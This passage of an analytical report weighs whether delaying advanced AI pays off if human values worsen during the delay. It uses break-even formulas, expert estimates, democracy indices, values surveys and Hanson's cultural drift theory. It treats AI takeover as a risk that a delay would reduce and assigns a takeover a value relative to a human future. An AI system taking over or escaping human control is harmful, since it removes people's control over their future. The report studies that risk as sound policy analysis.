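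An obvious reply is to launch first and let superintelligence solve the remaining problems. Dickens answers with a dilemma. If the AI has fixed values, people must get those values right beforehand. If it accepts correction from its owners, the first people to control it could use it to take over the world. One commenter proposed a middle way, an AI that lets its values change only through a legitimate process in which many parties sign off. Dickens replied that nobody knows how to build one, and that the rule against power grabs would itself be a fixed value that people had to specify correctly. (The commenter favoured a pause or a significant slowdown anyway.)

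Another commenter argued that the list contains only one real problem, the political struggle over who owns the AI. On this view, an AI that does what its owner would want on reflection will treat animals well if the owner cares about animals, and will share power if the owner thinks that fairest. Dickens accepted much of this, but thought that good people have almost no chance of winning such a struggle. If he is right, a pause raises F only if people use it to make a seizure of power harder, because even ten years of excellent moral philosophy would achieve little if the most ruthless faction still controlled the launch.

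Philosophy could still matter even if power were widely shared. Wei Dai, who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, sees the difficulty of philosophical questions as another reason to pause, and expects many of them to be wide open when advanced AI arrives. A superintelligence might not settle them, since it could be brilliant at engineering but poor at philosophy.

Estimates disagree about whether a later date raises or lowers F. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) contains the workings behind an earlier section's overall results, which compared short, medium and long waits for advanced AI. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill separately estimated the chance of a near-best future if AI takeover doesn't happen, assuming that companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Each row assumes success in the rows above it.

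| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80% / 87% / 80% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 96% / 95% | 99% / 97% / 96% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 20% / 14% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 55% / 40% | 35% / 42% / 40% |
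| All four | 21% / 27% / 16% | 4.4% / 6.8% / 4.3% |

(The published total for Taylor's 2045 estimate is 14%, but the four factors multiply to 16%.)

Part of the improvement between 2027 and 2035 comes from better preparation. Governments have time to get used to AI, and researchers have eight more years to work on philosophy, science and the design of institutions. Progress would probably be slower once AI began to speed up its own development, so institutions would get more warning of each new problem. By 2045, the authoritarian influence mentioned earlier outweighs these benefits. MacAskill puts the chance that the United States leads at 95% for 2027 and 50% for 2045, and considers extreme concentration of power far more likely if China leads.

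Taken literally, these figures mean that v, the yearly rate at which quality declines, is negative until about 2035 and positive afterwards, so no single rate would describe them. Two people who agree on this general pattern can still differ a lot. Moving the date from 2027 to 2045 would reduce F by about a quarter on Taylor's figures but by only 2% or 3% on MacAskill's. If the move raised survival from 80% to 90%, it would be worthwhile on MacAskill's figures but not on Taylor's.

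Some of the reasons apply to a deliberate delay better than others. A pause would also bring extra years of philosophy and institutional reform, but it might not slow progress after the launch. In these scenarios, AI arrives late partly because it is hard to build, and a treaty doesn't make it any harder. If computing power kept growing during the pause, progress could be faster afterwards. China's gain in influence would also depend on the pause's terms. An American pause would help China catch up, whereas a cap on both countries might keep their relative positions roughly the same.

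Taylor and MacAskill don't place much confidence in their numbers, several of which they describe as "illegible guesses". They initially expected later dates to be better, and they say that repeating the exercise on another day could easily rank the earliest date best. Their figures are better evidence that the direction is uncertain than that F will peak in 2035.

### A delay may save mostly the worst worlds

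*Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell, 2018) considers what kind of world needs saving. If diplomats narrowly prevent a nuclear war, they have saved a world in which nuclear war was a serious possibility. Such a world may be more violent than average, and its future may be worth less. Trammell concludes that minimising existential risk may not be enough to maximise expected value.

MacAskill and Trammell later gave a numerical example of this. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%; if it is badly run, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average F is 10% and the risk is 20%, the same figures that MacAskill used to illustrate the simple model. But 38 of every 40 catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so someone who learns that they have prevented one should be 95% confident that they live in that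 world, and should expect the future they saved to be worth 1.9% of the best feasible one. Preventing a catastrophe is therefore worth only about a fifth of what one would calculate from the average F.

MacAskill and Trammell use the example to compare kinds of work. This report extends it to a delay. Suppose a delay halves the risk in both worlds, from 2% to 1% and from 38% to 19%. Average survival rises from 80% to 90%, so the simple formula gives a break-even loss of 11.1%. The true figure is lower. Out of a hundred worlds of each kind, the delay saves nineteen badly run worlds worth 1 point each and one well run world worth 19 points, for a total gain of 38 points. The worlds that survive with the delay are worth 1,962 points altogether. If worse values lower the quality of all of them by the same proportion, a loss of 38 points, or 1.9%, cancels the gain.

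The simple formula goes wrong because the delay changes the mix of surviving worlds. More of the badly run worlds survive, which lowers the average value of surviving worlds from 12.0% to 10.9%. This 9.4% fall occurs before anyone's values change, and it uses up most of the 11.1%.

The size of the effect depends on how closely risk and quality go together. In every row below, average F is 10%, average risk is 20%, and the delay halves the risk in both worlds.

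| First world: F, risk | Second world: F, risk | Break-even loss, d* |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 10%, 20% | 11.1% |
| 12%, 15% | 8%, 25% | 10.5% |
| 19%, 2% | 1%, 38% | 1.9% |
| 19%, 38% | 1%, 2% | 22.1% |

A mild link between how safe a world is and how good it is hardly matters. The drop to 1.9% requires the safer world to be both nineteen times as safe and nineteen times as good as the more dangerous one. MacAskill and Trammell chose these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast.

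The last row reverses the link, and they give one reason this could happen. Nobody knows how much ability an AI can get from a given amount of computation. If it can get a great deal, AI will probably become dangerous faster, but the same computers could eventually support much more value. The worlds at greatest risk from AI would then also be the ones with the most potential value. They think the link with bad governance is stronger, although they consider this debatable.

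It also matters where values get worse. The delay would stop being worthwhile if badly run worlds alone lost more than 47% of their quality, or if well run worlds alone lost more than 2%. A decline that turned well run worlds into badly run ones would do the most damage. Turning two of the hundred would lose about 36 points, nearly the whole gain from halving the risk everywhere. If the delay instead turned two badly run worlds into well run ones, its benefit would almost double.

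A delay may also be more likely in well run worlds, where the risk is already low, because governments there are probably more able to negotiate and enforce a treaty on AI. If only those worlds delayed, their risk would fall from 2% to 1%, and their break-even loss would be 1%.

### Stopping when values start to worsen

In the examples so far, people choose the length of the delay at the start and keep to it. If they could watch how values changed and end the delay early, they might avoid most of the damage. In the next example, also new to this report, the launch risk is 20% today, 14% after five years and 10% after ten. Values are equally likely to hold steady or to decline. If they decline, F is 5% lower after five years and 30% lower after ten. Under the review plan, people wait five years, launch if values have begun to decline, and otherwise wait another five.

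| Plan | Expected value, as a share of a certain, undamaged future |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.80 |
| Wait five years | 0.84 |
| Wait ten years | 0.77 |
| Wait five years, then review | 0.86 |

A fixed ten-year delay is worse than launching at once, but a delay of up to ten years with a review halfway is the best plan. An objection that rules out a fixed delay may therefore not rule out one that can end early.

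If the review gave the wrong answer more than about 18% of the time, a fixed five-year delay would be better. That is a demanding standard when reviewers must detect a 5% fall in something nobody can observe directly. They would have to rely on signs such as cancelled elections or new limits on debate, which might appear too late.

Ending the delay also helps only if most of the damage is still to come. Suppose that a coup in the fifth year lowers F by 30% overnight. Launching immediately would then give an expected value of 0.60, while waiting another five years would give 0.63, because the coup has already lowered F and further research still reduces the risk. If the new regime might fall in the meantime, the case for waiting is stronger. A rule that ended the delay at the first sign of bad government would then lower the expected value it was meant to protect.

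Proposals for flexible delays usually base the end date on safety. *An AI Slowdown Is Better Than a Pause* favours halting progress until there is broad agreement that scientists understand the most powerful existing systems, then moving on to the next level. This avoids launching on a set date regardless of readiness. But the condition doesn't include values, so if understanding came slowly, the halt could continue for decades while values worsened.

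Temporary measures can also outlast their original purpose. Germany shut down its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and within months decided to abandon nuclear power. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* warns that a global moratorium could increase the risk of permanent tyranny. A government that had gained the power to enforce a moratorium might be reluctant to give up that power.

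### Who decides that the delay is over?

The review plan assumes that the people with the power to end the delay will still have good values when they use it. If values have worsened by then, theirs may have too, and they might not notice, because a society rarely sees its own new convictions as a decline.

One version of this objection, which has appeared in discussions of AI safety since at least 2019, is modeled on China's Cultural Revolution. In the late 1960s, students publicly shamed their teachers, and people competed to show their loyalty to a doctrine that kept changing. A society in that state might be unable to resist building superintelligence early and locking in its beliefs, even if haste made a takeover more likely. On this view, no country is immune to unstable contests over who appears most virtuous, and these contests drive moral change more than philosophers' slow convergence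 on better answers does. Hopes for a long reflection often assume such convergence.

A movement convinced that it has found the final truth could make its values permanent by launching AI during even a brief period in power, and it has an unusually strong motive to do so. Such episodes are usually expected to pass, since the Cultural Revolution lasted about ten years and longer trends, such as the decline of slavery, have survived many upheavals. That history would be reassuring only if launches happened at random times. Persistence, λ, might be low for ordinary changes in opinion and close to 1 for the rise of such a movement.

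A change in values can itself be the reason for a launch, in which case safety and quality fall together. The governance shocks discussed earlier also lead to a worse launch, but through war or disorder that makes people less careful. Suppose that a movement seizes control during the ten-year delay above, rushes the launch enough that the risk returns to 20%, and lowers F by 30%. Its launch is worth 0.56, compared with 0.90 for an undisturbed delay and 0.80 for launching today. The delay is still worthwhile if the chance of such a takeover is below about 29%.

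If the chance is 1% a year, it adds up to about 10% over a decade, and the ten-year delay is still much better than launching today. Over a century it adds up to 63%, so a hundred-year delay would be worse than launching today even if research eventually removed all of the launch risk. The objection is therefore much more serious for a long reflection than for a plan like the AI Futures Project's.

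Fear of a takeover by zealots could also end a delay before they gained power. A government that expected to lose the next election to a movement it feared might launch before the vote, with the risk still at 14%, to prevent the movement from making the decision. If the movement won, its leaders would have the same reason to launch before the following election. Both sides could sincerely believe that they were protecting good values.

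Requiring several governments to agree before the delay ends would make it harder for any one of them to end it badly. Suppose two countries each have an independent 10% chance of a political upheaval. If either can launch alone, there is a 19% chance that at least one has had an upheaval and could launch. If both must consent, the chance that both have had an upheaval is 1%. The real gap would be smaller, because political movements cross borders and a country in upheaval might break the treaty.

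A veto also makes it harder to end a delay in time. If values began to worsen in one country, the other might want to launch before they got any worse, but it would need the first country's permission.

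## Which assumptions decide the answer

A government voting on a ten-year delay can't settle these questions one at a time. It needs a view on how much risk the delay removes, what a takeover would be worth, how long values last after a launch, and how much the future depends on them. The earlier formulas combine into one test, which is new to this report. A delay is worthwhile if prevailing values worsen by less than

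[ΔS / (S + ΔS)] × (1 − M/F) / (λ × ε).

The first two factors determine how far F may fall, as derived earlier. Dividing that amount by λ × ε gives how much values may worsen.

### A base case and what moves it

Suppose a ten-year delay raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. Suppose also that a takeover is worth a fifth as much as a human future (M/F = 0.2), half of any value change persists (λ = 0.5), and F falls by the same percentage as the lasting change (ε = 1). The delay then breaks even if F falls by 8.9%, which happens if values worsen by about 18%. If people with good values hold 60% of the power today, their share could drop to about 49% before the delay did more harm than good.

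These inputs are middling picks from the ranges in earlier sections, not measurements. The table changes one at a time.

| Input | Base value | New value | Worsening of values at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | | | 18% |
| Risk removed, ΔS | 10 points | 1 point | 2.0% |
| Risk removed, ΔS | 10 points | 20 points (all of it) | 32% |
| Persistence, λ | 0.5 | 1 | 8.9% |
| Persistence, λ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 89% |
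| Value of a takeover, M/F | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.4% |
| Value of a takeover, M/F | 0.2 | 0 | 22% |
| Elasticity, ε | 1 | 2.7 | 6.6% |
| Elasticity, ε | 1 | 0.2 | 89% |

(The test treats ε as constant, which is only roughly right when the change in values is large.)

The risk that delay removes, persistence and elasticity can each change the answer by a factor of ten or more. The value of a takeover matters much less to anyone who thinks it is low, since moving M/F from zero to 0.3 only lowers the break-even point from 22% to 16%. It matters much more when M/F is close to 1, because going from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the loss from a takeover.

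A person can reject the delay without holding an extreme view. Suppose someone thinks it would remove 5 points of risk instead of 10, that a takeover would be worth half as much as a human future, that λ is 0.8 and that ε is 1.5. Together, these moderate departures from the base case lower the break-even point from 18% to 2.5%. Moderate departures the other way (15 points, M/F of 0.1, λ of 0.3 and ε of 0.7) raise it to 68%. Two reasonable people's break-even points could therefore differ by a factor of nearly thirty, regardless of their views on whether values are getting worse.

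### The inputs nobody has observed

The risk removed by delay has received the most attention of the four assumptions. Estimates still range from GiveWell's 0.125 points a year to Greenblatt's 5 or more, but researchers can revise them as they learn whether safety methods are improving. They can also study the aims of AI systems before launch, which would narrow the range for M/F somewhat.

Persistence is much harder to learn about, because no government has ever locked in its values. Elasticity depends partly on facts, such as whether groups with different aims will trade, and partly on which moral view is right. Another decade of political data would do little to clarify either.

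Unlike most of the other assumptions, persistence is partly a choice. If the countries controlling a launch bound themselves to let later generations revise the founding rules, and the commitment held, λ might fall from 1 to 0.5. A delay would then be justified even if values worsened by up to 18%, rather than 8.9%. With λ still at 1, the delay would have to remove twice as much risk to raise the limit nearly as far. People who want a long delay but fear what values will be like at the end of it therefore have good reason to work on keeping the founding rules open to revision.

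Doubting lock-in altogether helps the case for delay less than the table suggests. If human values keep changing after a launch, a rogue AI's values may change too. If both change at the same rate, the same share λ of the damage lasts whether it comes from a takeover or a bad government, so λ cancels out of the comparison. With the other inputs at their base values, the break-even point is 8.9% whether λ is 1 or 0.1. The break-even point can be as high as 89% only if takeovers do permanent damage and bad governments do not. That assumption is easy to defend if the takeover kills everyone and leaves no successor, but harder to defend otherwise.

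### How much democracy has declined

Whether 18% is a lot depends on how fast values change. The most detailed political record comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law, and checks on the government by courts and legislatures. Country experts, typically five or more per indicator, supply most of the ratings.

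The size of the recent decline in democracy depends on how countries are weighted. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) calculate that the average weighted by population has fallen 30% from its 2003 peak of 0.39, back to its 1978 level. The unweighted average has fallen only 10% from its 2012 peak of 0.41, while the average weighted by the size of countries' economies has fallen over 36% since 2000. The share of the world's people living in democracies has dropped further, from 50% in 2005 to 26% in 2025, partly because large countries near the threshold for democracy, most recently Indonesia, have fallen below it.

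In *The global development of value orientations, political support and democracy*, Hoffmann-Lange (2024) objects to the emphasis on population. She argues that the decline is concentrated in a few very large countries that were never models of liberal democracy, and that ignoring progress in many smaller ones is unnecessarily pessimistic. The average score across the 83 countries she compares rose by 0.07 between 1990 and 2020. Nord and colleagues answer that democracy is rule by the people, so it matters how many people have it.

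Neither weighting is quite right for a launch of advanced AI, because the countries and companies that matter are the few able to build such a system. Progress in Timor-Leste will not affect who controls the launch, and a decline in India may not either. Weighting by economic size comes closest, and it gives the steepest fall.

A second index shows a smaller decline. According to Axios' *Global democracy score hits historic low* (2025), the Economist Intelligence Unit's world democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 5.52 in 2006 to 5.17 in 2024, a loss of 6% in eighteen years. In the last year of that period it fell from 5.23 to 5.17, or about 1%.

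The next table shows three of these trends as yearly rates, extended over delays of different lengths. For comparison, it also gives the break-even point from the test, assuming that a one-year delay removes 1 percentage point of risk, a ten-year delay removes 10, and a fifty-year delay removes all 20. The other inputs stay at their base values.

| Delay | Break-even worsening | Economist Intelligence Unit trend | V-Dem trend, average country | V-Dem trend, by population |
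|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 10 years | 18% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 50 years | 32% | 17% | 33% | 56% |

On these figures, the one-year and ten-year delays are worthwhile under every trend, though only narrowly under the steepest. The test leaves out other catastrophes that might happen during the delay. Adding the background hazard of 0.1% a year used earlier lowers the break-even points to about 1.8%, 16% and 23%. If values follow V-Dem's population-weighted trend, a ten-year delay then comes close to breaking even.

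The fifty-year row is much less reliable because it assumes that a trend of about two decades will continue for five. V-Dem's own data suggest that such trends can reverse. If the population-weighted average is back where it was in 1978, with almost no net change over 47 years, it must have risen by over 40% by 2003, at nearly the same yearly pace as it has fallen since. A forecast made in 2003 by extending that rise would have been badly wrong. The V-Dem trends also start from peaks, so a decade picked at random would usually show a smaller fall, or none.

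### One country can change much faster than the world

World averages also hide sudden changes in single countries, and a single country might control the launch. The United States scored 0.75 on the Liberal Democracy Index in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025, a fall of 24%. V-Dem puts the 2025 score between 0.51 and 0.62, so the fall could be between 17% and 32%. The biggest declines were in checks on the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression. Election indicators hardly changed, partly because experts rescore many of them only in election years.

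Taken at face value, the drop in that one year was more than the base case allows for a whole decade. Such drops are rare, and only 36 of V-Dem's 25,464 yearly records since 1789 show a larger one. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940. Most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as they had been in 2015.

The typical change over ten years is small, but a few countries change a great deal, and someone planning a delay has to allow for both. If the country controlling the launch has a one-in-five chance of worsening by 30% during the decade, and otherwise doesn't change, the expected worsening is 6%, about a third of the break-even point. The chance would have to reach about 59% to cancel the benefit of the delay in the base case.

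The American decline also shouldn't be counted as a loss from any delay that begins after it. If the choice is between launching in 2030 and launching in 2040, what matters is whether institutions would be better or worse in 2040 than in 2030. If the United States regained its 2024 score between those years, its index would rise by 32%. Whether someone has a reason to wait or a reason not to depends on whether they think the country is at a low point or still partway down.

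### What surveys of values show

Democracy indices describe institutions, whereas the World Values Survey has recorded what ordinary people believe since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. They found that countries' values have grown further apart, most of all on questions that set individual freedom against obedience to the group. The Americas, Europe and Oceania became steadily more permissive, while Asia and Africa hardly changed.

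Some of the national changes are large. On a scale from 0 to 1, Australians' acceptance of divorce rose from 0.45 in their first survey to 0.74 in their latest. Spread over forty years, that is an increase of about 13% a decade. The share of Australians who thought obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

Researchers disagree about whether "emancipative values" are rising outside the West. These values favour free choice and equality of opportunity over deference. The political scientist Christian Welzel argues in *Why the Future Is Democratic* that they are rising slowly in every region. Foa, Mounk and Klassen (2022) reply in *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* that the surveys show no rise in less democratic countries. Among 29 countries that were not fully free in 1995, the average score went from 0.35 in the first survey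 after 1990 to 0.36 in the latest. China's score fell from 0.41 to 0.39, and Colombia's rose the most, by 0.14.

They trace the disagreement to Welzel's method of filling in missing years, which treats every difference between old and young people as a lasting difference between generations and then adds a further increase for each year. This method would make any country appear to be improving, including several where the survey answers moved the other way. Their criticism is convincing for the less democratic countries. Hoffmann-Lange reaches a similar result with a different set of countries and a narrower index, finding a large rise only in long-established liberal democracies.

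Support for democracy itself has moved less. In 37 of the 71 countries that Hoffmann-Lange could follow through at least three surveys, it changed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell by more than that in 22 countries and rose by more than that in 12. The United States was the only long-established democracy where it fell by as much as 0.10.

By liberal standards, then, public values mostly held steady or improved during the two decades when political institutions got worse. A religious traditionalist would see a steep decline in the Western figures. The World Values Survey began its eighth round in January 2024 and planned to continue it through 2026, so these comparisons mostly predate the recent changes in American politics.

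### Why neither kind of figure measures F

A country could hold fair elections, obey its courts, score close to 1 on V-Dem's index, and still vote to treat digital minds as property for the next billion years. The survey questions are even less directly related to such decisions. Hoffmann-Lange's index covers opinions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality, and nobody knows whether those opinions predict how a society would use a galaxy's resources.

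The link between public values and political power is also weak. Foa and colleagues tested whether countries became more democratic between 2013 and 2020 if their people held more emancipative values than their institutions reflected. This gap explained about 1% of the variation. Of the 37 countries predicted to become more democratic, seven did. A survey of the public is therefore poor evidence about who will be in charge of a launch ten years later.

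The test also requires a proportional worsening, which makes sense only if zero on the scale means no good values. The American score fell from 0.75 to 0.57, or by 24%, but the country's distance from a perfect score grew from 0.25 to 0.43, or by 72%. Both percentages are accurate, and the index doesn't determine which one belongs in the formula.

The democracy index is probably the better guide of the two, because V-Dem tracks several protections against concentrated power and overbearing majorities, which are the main dangers to the bargaining route described earlier. But it would miss some of the most important changes. For example, the national score might barely change if one company gained control of the most capable AI systems while elections and courts continued as before.

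### Hanson's forecast of cultural decline

Under Robin Hanson's theory of cultural drift, values could get much worse than any of these trends suggest. He explains the theory at length in an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*.

In his account, cultures evolve by natural selection, much as species do. This works if there are many cultures, bad ones fail quickly, and neither the cultures nor their surroundings change too fast. In 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant communities, most of them close to starvation. A village that adopted harmful marriage customs would soon disappear, and its neighbours would take over the land. The world economy took about a thousand years to double, so customs had time to adjust.

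All of those conditions have since changed. Nation states merged the villages into a few hundred national cultures, and the world's elites now share almost a single culture. Wealth and peace allow failing cultures to survive. The economy doubles in under twenty years, and young activists deliberately change customs for reasons that have little to do with whether the new customs will last. Technology and business practices still improve quickly because individuals and firms can vary them. But norms that a whole society shares, such as when to marry and how much attention each child needs, drift without correction. Hanson regards falling birth rates as the clearest symptom of this drift.

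He expects something like the fall of Rome, in which population shrinks, then the economy, then the rate of innovation. Societies would become less liberal, since he thinks they were liberal largely to keep up with successful rivals. Eventually, insular groups with many children would replace the present civilisation, as Christians replaced pagans in the Roman Empire. His main examples are the Amish and the Haredim, the strictest Orthodox Jews, both of whom double in number about every twenty years. He considers them good people, but expects a world they dominated to lose open inquiry, democracy and equality between the sexes.

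If the Amish, who number about 400,000, keep doubling every twenty years, there would be about 566,000 of them in ten years, still less than 0.01% of humanity, and 2.3 million in fifty. After 200 years there would be about 410 million, or 5% of the present world population. Hanson says they would dominate after another couple of centuries, but they would be a majority by then only if everyone else's numbers had fallen by about 95%. Matching today's population would take nearly 290 years. Counting the Haredim and similar groups brings these dates forward, but only by twenty years for each doubling of the starting number.

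Replacement therefore has almost no bearing on a ten-year delay, but the decline that precedes it might have more. If everything a reader values in present culture disappeared evenly over 200 years, a ten-year delay would account for a 5% worsening, well below the base case's break-even point of 18%. It would exceed the break-even point only under less favourable inputs, such as a takeover worth 80% of a human future. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, the interviewer's follow-up essay, places the end of innovation 50 to 100 years away, which implies that the decline starts slowly. If so, the loss over the next ten years would be even smaller.

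By contrast, if values kept changing at the same even pace, half of what the reader values would be lost over a century-long moratorium. In the base case, that is more than even eliminating the AI risk could justify. A moratorium meant to last only until advanced AI was safe might also outlast the ability to build it. Hanson now expects a long gap before AI and starships if civilisation declines first.

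Hanson's other views make it harder to use his forecast as an argument against delay. He doubts that anyone can lock in values, which means a low λ and a high break-even point. But he also thinks extinction risks are smaller than many people believe, and he has long been willing to regard AI systems as humanity's descendants, which would put M/F close to 1. Someone who shared that attitude would see little point in a delay even if culture were healthy.

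### Objections to the forecast

The interviewer finds much of the diagnosis persuasive but doubts the collapse. Hanson's link between population and innovation comes from economic models, especially one by Charles Jones, who warned that its results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think that progress now depends much less on the number of people, thanks to universities and research institutes. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Even so, projecting population and invention 200 years ahead is risky. The United Nations projects that population won't peak until around 2080, and much could change birth rates before or after that.

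AI is an even bigger reason for doubt. Hanson accepts that the economy and innovation can keep growing if machines can replace the missing people before the decline goes too far. He has been sceptical that this will happen in time, a view that *Considerations on Cultural Drift* calls "quite pessimistic given recent progress". A delay of the kind discussed here wouldn't necessarily prevent machines from replacing those people, because it would hold back only the most capable systems and existing ones would keep working.

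AI might not stop the drift itself, though. Hanson expects AI systems to take their values from human culture and to drift along with it. They would face stronger selection, since people can copy them until their wages barely cover the cost of running them. But if safety rules forbid them to develop their own culture, they will decline along with ours.

Another objection is that liberal societies might last by drawing members from high-fertility groups, which have always lost people to the society around them. European cities survived for centuries on migrants from the countryside, and in Israel each level of religious strictness seems to lose members to the less strict one below it. Hanson answers that people leave strict communities because there is a large and attractive civilisation to join, and that they would stop leaving once it had shrunk. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's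 Cultural Drift argument* suggests that the Amish might instead liberalise as they grow and recreate something like today's mixture themselves.

The same post raises a more basic difficulty. If an insular culture replaces a liberal one because it is better at surviving, selection is working as it should, and the outcome is bad only by the losing culture's standards. Hanson agreed that he is concerned about things the present culture values, and added that the collapse of such a widespread culture would do damage everywhere. That is a fair reply for anyone who shares those values, but it means the forecast gives a Haredi reader no reason to hurry AI development.

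The survey evidence also fits poorly with the idea of a single world culture, since countries' values are moving apart. In *World Value Drift*, Hanson calls this divergence "mildly good news", but he still thinks there is far too little variety. He expects the rest of the world to follow its elites, whose views are closer to Western opinion.

Hanson has described the outcome as "not existential". In his forecast, civilisations would keep rising and falling until one solved the problem, and the damage would become permanent only if a launch happened to lock in the values of a bad period.

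### Where delay wins and where it loses

Short delays that remove a lot of risk are worthwhile under nearly every assumption. In the base case, Greenblatt's two-year pause, which raises survival from 70% to 80%, is worthwhile unless values worsen by more than 20%. If all value change persists (λ = 1) and several things must go right separately (ε = 2.7), the break-even point falls to 3.7%, which is still above the 3.2% that two years of V-Dem's population-weighted decline come to. A collapse like the American one in 2025 would reverse the result under both sets of assumptions, but such collapses are rare. Pessimism about human values is therefore not enough to reject this pause, and a critic should instead argue that it would remove less than ten percentage points of risk or that a takeover would be nearly as good as a human future.

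Long delays that remove little risk do badly. In GiveWell's example, ten years of research lowered the risk from 5% to 3.75%. With the other inputs at their base values, that delay breaks even at 2.1%, and every trend in the table exceeds that figure. The delay could still be worthwhile if values held steady or improved, or if λ were very low and takeovers did permanent damage. Someone this optimistic about AI who also thinks political decline is likely to last should oppose the delay.

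The AI Futures Project's ten-year postponement falls in between. If it removes ten points of risk, it is worthwhile in the base case under all three trends. If λ is 1, the break-even point is 8.9%, above the average country's decline but below the population-weighted decline. If ε is 2.7 instead, the break-even point is 6.6%, and only the Economist Intelligence Unit's trend is below it. The linked risks described in the previous section could lower these break-even points further. The available evidence doesn't settle which of these cases is closest to the truth.

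More data on democracy would help only a little, because the three trends differ by a factor of about 4 over ten years, while plausible values of λ × ε range from 0.02 to 2.7, a factor of more than 100. For a delay of fifty years or more, even the direction of change is unknown, since V-Dem's population-weighted trend has reversed at least once in the past fifty years.
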